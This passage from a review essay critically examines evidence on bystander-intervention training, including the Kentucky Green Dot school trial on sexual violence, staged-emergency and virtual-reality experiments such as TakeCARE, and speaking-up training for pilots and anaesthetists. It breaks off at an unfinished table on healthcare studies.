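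A few pupils also account for most of the events. With 570 questionnaires per school, the shares in year 4 correspond to about 28 pupils in a Green Dot school and 36 in a comparison school. A pupil who ticks "10 or more" on all three questions adds 30 events to the school's total, so three such pupils would account for the whole difference of 88. The ratio of 0.79 is more trustworthy than the count of events prevented because it counts each pupil only once.

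It's unclear whether the programme worked better for boys or girls. The share reporting sexual violence in year 4 fell significantly among girls (0.73, interval 0.57 to 0.94) but not among boys (0.83, interval 0.66 to 1.05). The two intervals overlap for most of their length, though CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme reviews, reports an effect for girls and none for boys. A later analysis of the number of events found the opposite, with the largest fall among boys attracted only to girls and no significant fall among girls attracted only to boys.

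### Whether bystanders accounted for the fall

The programme's theory is that training leads to more intervention, which reduces violence. Bush and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis. If Green Dot reduces violence by changing an intermediate factor, such as how often pupils intervene, the difference in violence between the two groups should shrink after adjusting for that factor.

The researchers adjusted the results for two factors. One was acceptance of violence, measured by agreement with statements such as "Violence between couples is a private matter". The other was bystander action, measured by how often pupils had done things such as telling someone to stop harassing another person or discussing with friends how to prevent violence. The table shows how many fewer events Green Dot schools reported than comparison schools after each adjustment.

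| Adjusted for | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 121 | 88 |
| Acceptance of violence | 72 | 45 |
| Bystander action | 68 | 66 |
| Both | 22 | 28 |

Bush and colleagues conclude that acceptance of violence was more influential than bystander action. At their significance threshold of 0.01, the programme's effect over time was no longer significant after adjustment for acceptance (*p* = 0.02), but it remained significant after adjustment for bystander action (*p* = 0.003). The table supports their conclusion only for year 4, when acceptance accounts for about half of the gap and bystander action for a quarter. In year 3, each accounts for a little over 40 per cent.

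A second analysis, by stage of the programme, is harder to reconcile with the theory. After the talks, pupils in Green Dot schools reported more bystander action than pupils in comparison schools. That difference had disappeared by the time the opinion leaders had been trained and violence had fallen. Bush and colleagues suggest that pupils in safer schools had fewer occasions to intervene. This could be true, but it is untested because the questionnaire measured how often pupils intervened, not how often they had the chance.

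The acceptance results are also odd. At the final stage, Green Dot schools had lower acceptance of violence, as the researchers had predicted. But among all 26 schools, those with lower acceptance reported more sexual violence. Multiplying the two estimates gives an increase of about 35 events through lower acceptance. Bush and colleagues suggest that annual surveys may have been too infrequent to track the order of changes. With 26 schools and several factors in the model, the result may also be noise, but then the evidence that acceptance explains the fall in violence is equally weak.

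The change in acceptance was also small. *Bystander Program Effectiveness to Reduce Violence Acceptance* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2018) reported average year 4 scores for agreement with rape myths of 4.95 in Green Dot schools and 5.37 in comparison schools, on a scale from 0 to 21. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation. A shift that small would be unlikely to cut the number of offenders by a fifth unless it was concentrated among the pupils most likely to offend.

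Mennicke, Bush and colleagues (2021), in *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth*, analysed individual pupils, separating the fifth who had seen one parent abuse the other from the rest. Pupils with more training accepted violence less, and pupils who accepted violence less reported less dating violence, especially if they had seen abuse at home. But only schools were randomly assigned to the programme, and the pupils who got more training, such as opinion leaders and volunteers, may have been less tolerant of violence to begin with. The analysis also left out bystander action, so it cannot show whether pupils' interventions made a difference.

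In all these analyses, the supposed causes and the outcome come from the same questionnaire. The same pattern would appear if pupils who wanted to make a good impression both disagreed with rape myths and denied having forced anyone into sex. The trial is therefore better evidence that the programme reduced violence than that bystanders caused the reduction by intervening.

### Whether harm shifted to sexual minorities

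Coker, Bush and colleagues (2020), in *Bystander Program Effectiveness to Reduce Violence and Violence Acceptance*, examined whether Green Dot also helped pupils who were not attracted exclusively to the opposite sex. These pupils filled in about a seventh of the 74,836 questionnaires in the analysis. At the start, they faced much more violence than other pupils. About 31 per cent of the girls and 27 per cent of the boys reported suffering sexual violence in the past year, compared with 21 per cent of other girls and 11 per cent of other boys.

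Green Dot did not visibly help sexual minority pupils with most kinds of violence. Among heterosexual pupils, the share suffering sexual violence was 16 per cent lower in Green Dot schools than in comparison schools in year 3, and 17 per cent lower in year 4. Among sexual minority pupils, it was 2 per cent lower in year 3 and 1 per cent lower in year 4, which is almost no difference. The one clear gain for them was a fall in stalking in year 3.

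Nason (2026), a doctoral student at Michigan State University, writes in *A Power, Gender, and Network Conscious Review of College Student Bystander Behaviors* that studies suggest bystander programmes "may shift harm from majority to minority students". This could happen if bystanders stop offenders in one setting and the offenders then turn to people bystanders are less inclined to protect.

The Kentucky figures don't show such a shift in sexual violence. If harm had moved to minority pupils, their ratios should have risen above 1 as those for other pupils fell, but they stayed level. In year 2 the share of minority pupils suffering physical dating violence was 23 per cent higher in Green Dot schools, a barely significant increase. However, the ratio was back below 1 in the next two years, and an analysis with dozens of comparisons will produce a few such results by chance.

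The intervals are wide, though. The one for sexual violence against minority pupils in year 4 runs from a 17 per cent fall to a 19 per cent rise. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the difference in effect between minority pupils and the rest could be chance, so the results don't establish that the programme worked worse for minority pupils. For committing sexual violence, the year 4 ratios were fairly close, at 0.85 for minority pupils and 0.79 for the rest.

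Coker and colleagues point out that the curriculum never mentioned sexual orientation, and that staff in a homophobic school may not think of sexual minority pupils as opinion leaders. They recommend recruiting these pupils and teaching bystanders to respond to homophobic teasing.

### After the pupils left school

Coker, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Post cluster-randomized controlled trial*, followed final-year pupils from 23 of the 26 schools into adulthood. Of 3,389 who completed an online questionnaire in their last term, 1,986 (59 per cent) answered at least one yearly follow-up by 2018. The rate of sexual violence was lower among former Green Dot pupils only in the last survey, when 2.1 per cent said they had committed it in the past year, against 3.4 per cent of those from comparison schools (adjusted ratio 0.62, 0.48 to 0.81). Coker and colleagues conclude that the training was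 not consistently linked to less violence in the long term.

That caution is justified, because the percentages correspond to at most about 23 people in one group and 30 in the other. A simple calculation from these numbers gives an interval of roughly 0.36 to 1.04, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The published interval is much narrower, possibly because methods that allow for clustering can understate the uncertainty when there are few schools.

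*How Does Green Dot Bystander Training in High School and Beyond Impact* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same group of school-leavers, shows how selective the dropout was. The researchers had surveyed 11,285 final-year pupils in class, and only 17 per cent completed the last survey. Women made up 70 per cent of those who stayed in the analysis but 44 per cent of those who dropped out, and the dropouts had accepted violence and sexism more from the start. The people most likely to offend had therefore largely left the study. On four of five measures of attitude, former Green Dot pupils no longer differed from the others.

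A lasting effect would have been hard to detect because half of the school-leavers from comparison schools said they had taken Green Dot training since leaving, often at college, as had 69 per cent of those from Green Dot schools. But the 2025 paper reports that people who had further bystander training after school had no lower rates of violence than people who had never had any, so the later training does not seem to have helped.

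### Other schools and colleges

Katie Edwards of the University of New Hampshire, where Bringing in the Bystander originated, led a cluster-randomised trial of its high-school version. According to Mennicke and colleagues, the programme reduced the dating violence that pupils had committed and suffered in the past two months. Green Dot is therefore not the only bystander programme reported to reduce violence among schoolchildren. But two months is a short period for counting rare events, and Mennicke's summary covers dating violence, not sexual violence in general.

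In a third school trial, of a programme called Coaching Boys into Men, sports coaches talked to their male athletes about treating girlfriends with respect. Coker and colleagues cite the trial as similar to theirs because the athletes reported committing less physical dating violence over time. Both findings concern violence within couples, which other pupils seldom witness directly. A change in what boys consider acceptable would explain both findings at least as well as friends stepping in would.

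The evidence from colleges is much weaker. In 2010, Coker's team invited 7,945 undergraduates at the University of Kentucky to take an online survey, and 43 per cent completed it. Students with the full Green Dot training reported more bystander behaviour than students with none. CrimeSolutions describes this as a randomised experiment, but the researchers randomised only who was invited to the survey, and students chose whether to attend the training. Another 159 students had no bystander training but were volunteers or clients of the university's violence-prevention centre. They too reported more bystander behaviour than students who had neither the training nor contact with the centre. People who get involved seem to intervene more even without the training.

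The same team then compared the Kentucky campus with two others that had no bystander programme. Students at the Kentucky campus reported a quarter less unwanted sex (a ratio of 0.75), and the difference was larger for unwanted sex involving alcohol or drugs (0.64). These differences are close to those in the school trial. But because only one campus had the programme and only two did not, no statistical method can separate the programme's effect from the effects of other differences between the campuses, including their parties, admissions and policing.

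Coker's group also planned a larger comparison that could have partly solved this. The registry entry, Veeva's *Multi College Bystander Efficacy Evaluation*, describes a study of up to 24 colleges with different programmes, meant to identify which components prevent violence and at what cost. No results on violence seem to have appeared.

### Why this trial disagrees with the pooled results

The meta-analyses found no effect of bystander programmes on whether participants committed or suffered assaults, but the Kentucky trial found that the share of pupils committing them fell by about a fifth. The Kentucky result is consistent with the Campbell review. The usual conversion gives a standardised effect of about 0.14 for a fall from 6.3 to 5.0 per cent, which is well inside the review's interval for committing assault, and the review had too few studies to detect an effect of this size. The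 larger review by Porat's team is harder to reconcile with the Kentucky result, since its average for bystander programmes was close to zero.

More training probably does not explain the remaining difference. Half of the pupils heard a talk of less than an hour, and about one in eight had five hours of training, an average of roughly one hour per pupil. Many college programmes in the reviews gave each participant more. The Kentucky programme did last longer, with educators returning for four years, and it was more closely supervised. Researchers listened to recordings of the sessions and retrained educators who strayed from the curriculum. Coker and colleagues think this supervision may have contributed to the programme's success.

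Coverage of the whole school is a more likely explanation, since most trials in the reviews could not detect whether trained people protected others. But bystander action did not rise in the final years, which weakens this explanation unless pupils had fewer occasions to act. Coverage could also have worked if opinion leaders made violence less respectable and potential offenders held back.

Biased answers could also produce the disagreement. Pupils knew whether their school had the programme, and Coker and colleagues accept that those in Green Dot schools may have under-reported violence. But reports of suffering violence fell as well, and a victim has less reason than an offender to hide it. Better recognition of abuse should, if anything, have raised these reports. Pupils in Green Dot schools also reported missing school because of violence fewer times, by 39 in year 3 and 25 in year 4,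 though the second figure is only borderline. The response rate fell from 93 to 77 per cent over the trial, but it was similar in both groups, so dropout alone would not explain the gap. None of the analyses checked the answers against police, medical or disciplinary records.

With only 26 schools in the trial, chance could have affected the results more than the number of questionnaires suggests. The comparison schools had no programme, yet their average count went from 211 to 281, then to 245. Two schools left the trial, and the researchers used those schools' last available results in place of the missing data. In their advance calculation for comparing individual pupils, they assumed the programme would halve physically forced sex, but the effects they found were much smaller. When a trial is too small to detect a modest effect reliably, any statistically significant estimate tends to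 be too large, because overestimates are more likely to reach significance. A true reduction of a tenth would fit the data almost as well as a reduction of a fifth.

The evaluators were also close to the programme. The University of Kentucky, where Green Dot began, ran the trial, and Edwards trained the educators and helped to check their teaching. One of the trial's authors worked for the state association of rape crisis programmes, whose committee had chosen Green Dot for testing. The trial's funder, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, supervised its design and conduct. The researchers named sexual violence committed by pupils as the main outcome in their agreement with the funder, and they did not analyse any data until collection ended. These precautions limit how far anyone could have steered the result, though the researchers did not register the trial publicly until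 2013, three years after it began.

The many publications on Green Dot add less support than their number suggests. CrimeSolutions rates the program "Promising" based on three studies, but two of them analyse the same 26 schools and the third is the 2010 campus survey. The papers on attitudes, sexual minorities, parental violence and adulthood also use pupils from those schools, so any quirk in the original draw of schools affects all of them. A second school-wide trial, run by a team that did not help develop Green Dot and counting violence without relying on pupils' answers, would be more useful than any further analysis of the first.

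## Experiments that watched what trained people did

Almost no trial of bystander training, including the one with Kentucky pupils, has checked participants' answers against an outside record. Researchers can instead stage a situation that calls for intervention and watch what people do. Few have done so, partly because the situations that matter most are the hardest to stage. According to *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, experimenters cannot ethically have actors stage violence in front of people who believe it is real. Most experiments on helping therefore use emergencies without violence.

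### A lecture and a man on the floor

In 1978 the psychologist Arthur Beaman and his colleagues tested whether learning why bystanders fail to help makes people more likely to help. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a revision page for school psychology students, describes the method. The researchers divided 80 psychology students into four groups of 20. One group watched a 50-minute film about Latané and Darley's work, with re-enactments of their experiments. Another heard a lecture of the same length based on the film, without the re-enactments. A third heard a lecture on emotion and obesity, and the last group had no lesson.

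Two weeks later each student came to what seemed to be a different study, about communication. A woman secretly working for the researchers arrived at the same time. A sign in the first room sent them to another, where they found a man lying on the floor, apparently in need of help. The researchers had told the woman not to help or mention him. They counted a student as helping if he or she went to the man, called out to him, told the woman they should get help, or reported him to the experimenter.

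Of the students who had learned about bystanders, 42.5 per cent helped, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The bystander film worked no better than the bystander lecture, and the obesity lecture made no difference. Men and women helped about equally often.

The scene was a good test of the lesson because the woman's silence gave the student a reason to think that nothing was wrong, and her presence gave the student someone to share the responsibility with. The lecture had explained both of these crowd effects, which many bystander programmes seem to leave out.

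The result is weaker than its fame suggests, though. The percentages correspond to 17 of 40 students against 10 of 40, a difference of seven people. A simple calculation puts the difference at 17.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 38. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. A test that looks only for improvement just reaches the usual one-in-twenty threshold.

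The lesson may also have led students to suspect that the emergency was staged. They had just learned how psychologists stage emergencies, and then they came across a man on the floor during a psychology study. The researchers asked afterwards whether anyone had connected the two sessions, and excluded the three students who had. Others may have been suspicious without admitting it. A student who saw through the act might have played along or ignored the man, so suspicion could have raised or lowered the rate of helping.

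If the effect is real, a single lecture is worth giving because it costs almost nothing. But more than half of the students who had heard the lecture on why people walk past still did not help the man. Helping him was also easy. A student who asked whether he was all right would have lost only a few seconds if he was just resting, whereas a guest who wrongly accuses a friend of planning an assault may end the friendship.

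### Staged thefts

Thefts are easier to stage than assaults, and in the 1970s several psychologists staged them in public places. Bickman and Green (1977), in *Situational Cues and Crime Reporting*, tested whether signs would make people report shoplifting. The signs explained how to report it and gave one of three reasons for doing so. They slightly improved attitudes to reporting, but had no effect on whether people who witnessed a staged theft intervened. Decades later, Porat's team found the same gap between ideas and behavior by pooling questionnaires, whereas Bickman and Green observed the behavior directly.

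In Bickman and Green's second study, a person working for them told the bystander that what they had just seen was shoplifting, which strongly influenced reporting. The remark made clear what was happening but didn't explain how or why to report it. It also came at the moment of the theft, whereas people have to remember a sign or a training session. One trained person who says aloud what is going on might therefore prompt several untrained people to act, although the experiment didn't test that.

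Other experimenters varied whether bystanders had agreed to take responsibility. For *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Moriarty staged thefts of a portable radio from an unattended blanket at Jones Beach, New York, in the summer of 1972. Some of the people nearby had agreed beforehand to watch the owner's things. They were more likely than the others to notice the theft, and those who noticed were more likely to stop it. Moriarty repeated the experiment in New York cafeterias with a suitcase, and again people who had made a commitment were more likely to intervene.

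The five-step model doesn't easily explain the effect on noticing, because in the model people notice a situation before they take responsibility for it. On the beach, people who had already accepted responsibility noticed more. That fits Burn's suggestion that party hosts and designated drivers should treat keeping watch as part of their role. It may also help explain why programmes that teach warning signs haven't clearly improved noticing, since students who learn the signs still go to parties without having agreed to look out for anyone in particular.

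*Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (Austin, 1979) found in a preliminary test that a verbal commitment was "absolutely necessary" for people to intervene. In the main experiments, women often helped whether the loss was large or small, while men often helped only when it was large. These studies show that a brief request, made in advance to a particular person, can change what that person does. But none of them trained anybody, and guarding a stranger's radio doesn't involve judging a friend's behaviour.

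### The parked car

Virtual reality lets researchers test people in situations closer to sexual violence without endangering anyone or deceiving participants about whether the scene is real. Ernest Jouriles and the rest of the team behind the TakeCARE video developed the simulations that most of the training studies use. *Adverse Consequences to Assisting Victims of Campus Violence* (Krauss, Jouriles and colleagues, 2017) describes the version for college students.

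The participant puts on a headset and seems to be sitting in the passenger seat of a parked car, with a computer-generated male student at the wheel. A trained actor controls the student's movements and speaks his lines live, so the student can answer whatever the participant says. A research assistant explains the situation, for example that the two are friends leaving a party, and asks the participant to talk as they normally would with a friend.

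Each scene lasts two to four minutes. In one, the driver mentions that a friend who has passed out is being taken into a back bedroom at the party. In another, he points out a woman who has just thrown her backpack at her boyfriend during an argument. In the third, he says he plans to go back to the party to have sex with a woman who is very drunk. Two more scenes, about academic decisions, help disguise the study's purpose. The actor has nine set statements for each scene and can say them in any order. Recordings showed that the actors kept to the script 99 per cent of the time.

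Researchers then listen to the recordings and score each response from 0 to 6 for how clear it is, how soon the participant would act, and how likely the action is to prevent harm.

- A participant who says "OK" to everything, or suggests leaving the couple alone, scores 0.
- One who expresses concern but has no clear plan might score 3, and so might one who proposes to act at once in a way that is unlikely to work.
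- One who sets out a plan for immediate action that would probably prevent harm safely scores 6.

Adding up the three scenes gives a total between 0 and 18. Two people scored half of the recordings independently and agreed almost perfectly.

This tests only some of the five steps. The driver tells the participant what is happening, so there is little to notice, and lines such as "She's really drunk, she probably has no idea where she is right now" leave little doubt that there is a problem. No crowd is present to look calm or share the responsibility. It does test whether the participant accepts the responsibility and knows what to say. The participant only has to talk and never has to get out of the car.

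### What TakeCARE changed

The TakeCARE video lasts 24 minutes and has three scenes. In each, a narrator explains how friends could prevent the harm, stop it or give support afterwards. Its designers focused on one outcome, looking after friends, and tried to achieve it only by raising bystander efficacy. According to CrimeSolutions, the video tells students that "it's not so important what you do, but that you do something."

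*TakeCARE, a Video Bystander Program to Help Prevent Sexual Violence* (Jouriles, McDonald and colleagues, 2016) reports that an early version of the program raised efficacy and reported intervention in a small trial with 96 college students, and describes two larger college trials that followed. All three trials relied on questionnaires. Later trials moved to high schools, and *Increasing Bystander Behavior to Prevent Adolescent Relationship Violence* (Jouriles, McDonald and colleagues, 2019) added the car. Every trial randomly assigned students to watch TakeCARE or be in a control group, and most of the control groups watched a video on study skills.

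| Participants | When measured | Method | Difference between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 psychology students at two universities | 1 month | Questionnaire | More reported intervention, higher efficacy |
| First-year students at one university | 2 months | Questionnaire | More reported intervention, higher efficacy |
| 1,295 pupils in 66 high-school classes | Up to 3 months | Questionnaire | More situations met, more reported intervention |
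| 165 high-school pupils | 1 week and 6 months | Simulation and questionnaire | More action in the simulation both times, more reported intervention at 6 months |
| 299 first-year students | About 2 months | Simulation | Average score of 12.2 against 10.9 out of 18 |

In the last of these studies, about two-thirds of the students had watched the video in their first two weeks at university. The gap of 1.35 points is a standardised effect of about 0.31 (interval roughly 0.07 to 0.55). Trained students averaged about 4.1 per scene and untrained students 3.6, so both groups typically went a little beyond expressing concern without a plan. The video improved what students said, but it didn't take them from silence to a good plan.

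An effect of 0.31 is close to the 0.27 that Kettrey and colleagues calculated from students' own reports. If trained students had only learned which answers to give on a questionnaire, they should have done no better in the car. This gives some reason to trust the questionnaires, though students who want to please the researchers might also talk sensibly to an actor while being recorded. The comparison was also an extra analysis in a study designed for another purpose.

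The 2019 trial has the best evidence on how long the effect lasts, because the same pupils returned to the simulations after six months and those who had watched TakeCARE still did more than the control group. Its published summary gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it whether the gain had shrunk. Each group had only about 80 pupils, all from one school. Girls did more than boys in the simulations, but in the questionnaires only boys reported intervening more after the video than boys in the control group did.

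The designers expected the video to work by making students more confident, but the results are mixed. Increased confidence accounted for part of the effect in the small early trial, the 2019 trial and one of the two larger college trials, but not in the other. Among the 299 first-year students, those who had watched the video scored higher in the car but were about as confident as the rest (77.4 against 76.6 out of 100), so measuring only confidence would have missed the video's effect.

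A pupil's self-reported total also depends on how many risky situations the pupil meets, which complicates the results of the trial in 66 classes. For most items, pupils could answer that a situation hadn't come up or that it had and they did nothing, and the researchers scored both answers as zero. Pupils who had watched TakeCARE reported meeting more such situations, probably because they had learned to recognise them. They may therefore have had higher totals because they noticed more situations, even if they were no readier to act in each one. Only 921 of the 1,295 pupils had complete data.

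In *TakeCARE, a Video to Promote Bystander Behavior on College Campuses*, Jouriles, Sargent and colleagues tried to repeat and extend the college results. Students again reported intervening more after watching the video, however they watched it. The effect was stronger among those who thought their university responded to reports of sexual violence. Although these results come from questionnaires, it is plausible that people use more of what they learn where they expect someone to take them seriously.

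### What happens to people who step in

Krauss and colleagues also asked students at two universities what had happened when they tried to help someone at risk. About a third of each sample had tried to help during their first months at college. Of these, 16 per cent at one university and 20 per cent at the other had suffered at least one bad consequence, such as threats, harassment, injury or getting into trouble. Between 5 and 9 per cent said they had been physically hurt.

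Students who had been hurt or got into trouble were less confident about intervening, and at the university that ran the simulations, they also scored lower in the car simulation. The correlations were small (between −0.12 and −0.24), and the study can't show which came first. Less skilled bystanders may get hurt more often, or people who have been hurt may become hesitant.

Students who had watched TakeCARE reported fewer injuries. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2021) overstate this result in *Virtual Reality or Augmented Reality as a Tool for Studying Bystander Behaviors* when they say that training decreased the negative consequences. Only nine students at that university had been hurt. The difference was just inside the conventional threshold for significance on one statistical test (*p* = 0.047) and outside it on another that was better suited to such small numbers (*p* = 0.07). The video made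 no detectable difference to whether students got into trouble.

### How well the simulations stand in for real situations

Before using the car to evaluate training, Jouriles's team tried the method on 91 college students. The students went through seven scenes, four of which involved a risk of unwanted sexual contact. In *Measuring bystander behavior to prevent sexual violence*, the team reported that students who did more in the simulations also felt more responsible and more confident, and stated a stronger intention to intervene. Two months later, those students also reported having intervened more in real life. The review *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality* suggests on this basis that such a tool might serve as a proxy for real behaviour.

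This check is partly circular, because the researchers built the simulations out of distrust for self-reports and then used self-reports to test them. The agreement between the two is still encouraging, since simulations that measured nothing real would be unlikely to predict students' answers two months later. But it can't show whether the simulations or the self-reports are closer to what students do at parties.

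The agreement is also loose. In the study by Krauss and colleagues, students' scores in the car correlated with their bystander efficacy at 0.36, so the two share about 13 per cent of their variation. Scores in one scene correlated with scores in another at between 0.33 and 0.44, so a student who handled the drunk friend well might handle the arguing couple badly. By the standard formula, a total from three such scenes has a reliability of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect. This noise makes differences between groups look smaller than they are and makes the score a poor guide to how any one person would behave.

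Other laboratory tasks include the influence of friends, which a conversation with an actor leaves out. In one experiment, 78 pairs of male peers drank either an alcoholic or a non-alcoholic drink and then had a chance to prevent sexual aggression towards a woman. Men with higher bystander efficacy were more likely to intervene successfully because they made more helpful remarks to the other man, whether or not they had drunk alcohol. However, the researchers didn't train anyone, and men who are already confident may differ from others in ways that training can't produce. The studio party in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* is closer to a real evening because guests have to notice the signs of an assault for themselves. But that study aimed to develop the method and see how guests behaved, and it didn't compare trained with untrained guests.

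*Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of RealConsent2.0* describes a plan for a larger trial of 605 men aged 21 to 25 in Atlanta, Georgia, and Lincoln, Nebraska. Each man will take a new version of RealConsent with added material on alcohol, the original version, or an unrelated programme. The researchers will assess how the men behave as bystanders in virtual reality, including after drinking. The trial's registration, *Promoting Prosocial Bystander Behavior in Intoxicated Men*, lists the simulation and a questionnaire as two measures of the same main outcome. If the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether the programme works, the trial will show how much the choice of measure has affected earlier results. It would also show whether the training still works after men have been drinking, which matters because many of the situations that students rehearse happen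 at parties.

Surveillance footage shows what people do outside the laboratory, but *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* notes that researchers can't control the other factors that might explain their behavior. Footage also doesn't show which bystanders have been trained, which makes it harder to evaluate training. Studies of real incidents are still useful as a baseline. According to *Bystander Effect*, researchers who examined public conflicts in three cities found that intervention was the norm. If people without special training usually step in when a fight breaks out in the street, training can add less there than in situations where the danger is unclear, which the experiments with the man on the floor and the talkative driver reproduce least well.

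## Training professionals to challenge colleagues and superiors

An anaesthetist who suspects that a surgeon is making a mistake is better trained to read the signs than a student at a party. But the signs may still have a harmless explanation, and the surgeon knows more about surgery than she does. An observation like hers, which may mean serious danger or nothing, is an ambiguous danger signal. She also has to work with the surgeon again, and he may influence her career. Pilots and police officers face similar situations, and so does an AI researcher who doubts that a senior colleague's experiment is safe. Evidence about training in medicine, aviation and policing is therefore more relevant to AI laboratories than evidence from student programmes.

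Workplace researchers use "speaking up" to mean voicing a concern to a colleague or superior who could act on it. If that fails, a professional can escalate by taking the concern to someone with the authority to stop or change the activity.

Professionals challenge colleagues and superiors without special training, though not reliably. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* describes a survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 771 of whom had worked in clinical settings. In the previous month, 88 per cent had had a concern about patient safety, and 69 per cent had prevented a colleague from making an error. More than a third had kept quiet in a risky situation. Some trainees must have done both, since the last two shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

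### Graded challenges in the cockpit

In December 1978 a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but never made him see how urgent the problem was. Ten people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended assertiveness training for crew members.

Airlines later adopted crew resource management, or CRM, which teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them. Courses cover communication, leadership, dividing work and checking each other's actions. They teach junior crew to voice doubts and captains to ask for them. Student programmes usually train only the bystander, because the person being challenged may be a stranger at a party, whom the programme can't train to listen.

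Instructors often teach a graded series of challenges. For the fuel problem, it might go like this:

1. The first officer asks a question: "Have you seen how much fuel we have left?"
2. She states the concern: "We have fifteen minutes of fuel, and I'm worried."
3. She proposes an action: "We need to land now."
4. If the captain still gives no sensible answer, she takes control.

The two-challenge rule is a shorter version, in which a crew member who has challenged the pilot twice without an adequate response takes over. Starting gently means a false alarm does little harm, since a question about fuel offends nobody if there is plenty. With a fixed rule, the first officer also doesn't have to decide under pressure when to stop being polite.

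*Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (1996), by Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and her colleagues, reports three studies of how people learn to make such challenges. The first, with 149 college students, found that assertiveness has several parts, only some of which were related to performance on a team decision-making task. The second, with 225 business students, compared students' descriptions of their own assertiveness with ratings from their teammates. How well the two agreed depended on whether the questions were about personal life, strangers or work. A person who can complain to a waiter may be unable to contradict a teammate, so a general questionnaire about assertiveness is a poor guide to what people will do at work.

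In the third study, 60 students received training, some of which aimed to change their attitudes and some to teach the skill. Both kinds made students think better of assertiveness in a team, but their behaviour changed only after they practised and got feedback. A summary under the same title, *Training Team Performance-related Assertiveness*, lists what the researchers counted as assertive, including raising possible problems, questioning anything unclear, maintaining an opinion and giving a teammate feedback on performance.

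This experiment is the cleanest evidence that a programme can change what people think about speaking up without changing whether they do it. But it was small, it used students as teammates, and nobody in the task could damage anyone's career. According to the summary, employers may keep buying lectures anyway because they are cheaper and because organisations often have to rely on instructors who aren't training specialists and feel uncomfortable running role-plays.

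Results from real aircraft are less encouraging. O'Connor, Jones, McCauley and colleagues (2012) examined CRM training among US naval aviators, using 172 responses to a knowledge test and measures of 553 aviators' attitudes. The aviators generally knew the material, thought the training useful and agreed with its principles, but the researchers found no good evidence that it affected the rate of mishaps between 1997 and 2007. This doesn't show that the training failed, because mishaps are rare and have many causes, and a service that trains all its aviators has no untrained group for comparison.

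Hospitals later adopted CRM too. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 20 studies in acute care, O'Dea and colleagues found a large effect on knowledge and behaviour and a small one on attitudes. They found no support for an effect on patient outcomes or a lasting effect on staff. Porat's team found the opposite pattern in programmes against sexual violence, which changed ideas much more than behaviour. One likely reason is that CRM covers routine teamwork, such as reading back an instruction, which staff can practise every day. Challenging a superior is only a small part of the course, so an average over all teamwork behaviour doesn't show whether staff got better at it.

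### An operation with three staged mistakes

Medicine borrowed the graded challenge from aviation and turned it into short formulas. One, called CUS, has three increasingly forceful statements: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable", "This is a safety issue". CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's teaching hospitals, recommends that each work area agree on one standard way of communicating concerns, so that colleagues recognise a concern when they hear one. These formulas have to be short. When one programme gave social work students a wallet card with six steps for difficult conversations, they liked the card but found the steps too hard to follow in practice.

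The best test of training in speaking up ran from March 2008 to February 2011 at the Center for Medical Simulation in Boston (Raemer, Kolbe, Minehart and colleagues, 2015, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*). The participants were fully qualified anaesthetists from five Boston institutions taking a compulsory course in managing crises, so the trial avoided the problem of helpful people being more likely to volunteer for training.

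All participants attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, the 35 in the trained group before a simulated operation and the 36 in the control group after it. According to the registry entry, *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the control group had a class on resuscitation before the operation instead. The workshop explained why speaking up matters, taught ways to phrase a concern, and included role-play. According to a copy of the registration on the website Syfrah, the doctors learned the two-challenge rule and a technique called advocacy with inquiry, in which the speaker says what she has seen and why it worries her, then asks for the other person's view.

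During the simulated operation, three things went wrong:

- The surgeon fell asleep.
- A nurse switched on a speakerphone when it was inappropriate to do so.
- Air entered the patient's veins, a dangerous complication, and a fellow anaesthetist ordered the wrong treatment.

Raemer and colleagues analysed videos of what each doctor did and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any of the three events. They describe speaking-up behaviour as "deeply rooted and difficult to change, at least with education alone".

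The trial's strengths are that researchers watched what the doctors did instead of asking them about it, the doctors were experienced, and the person at fault was different in each event. Its main weakness is its size. With about 35 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.67, which is larger than the effects on behaviour in the student trials. It would miss an effect of 0.31, the size of TakeCARE's in the parked-car simulation, about three times in four. The result therefore makes a large improvement unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

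The setting may also have made the comparison less clear. Doctors in a course on crises expect something to go wrong, so the untrained group was probably more watchful than on an ordinary working day. The registry entry also lists 310 participants in one place and 71 in another, with no explanation.

Practice seems to have been necessary for the students in Smith-Jentsch's experiment, but the workshop's role-play wasn't enough for the anaesthetists. A 50-minute session that also covers the reasons, the techniques and the rules leaves each person only a few minutes to rehearse, which may have been too little. Or the doctors may already have known how to phrase a concern and held back for other reasons.

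The debriefings after the operation support the second explanation. The obstacles doctors mentioned most often were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience, and the repercussions they expected. Better phrasing removes none of these obstacles, though asking a question makes uncertainty easier to admit.

The things doctors most often said had helped were realising that the situation called for speaking up, having a set formula for doing so, being certain about the consequences, knowing the person, and getting a second opinion or other help. Doctors named knowing the person as both a help and an obstacle, presumably because correcting a friend is easier in some ways and more awkward in others. For ambiguous signals, a second opinion looks like the most useful of these aids, because it lets someone check a suspicion with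 a third person before challenging anyone.

### What other training in medicine changed

*Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies of attempts to help healthcare staff speak up. Most of the studies were American, and most had inconclusive results. In the studies in the table, one outcome often improved while a closely related one didn't.

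| Who took part | Training | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
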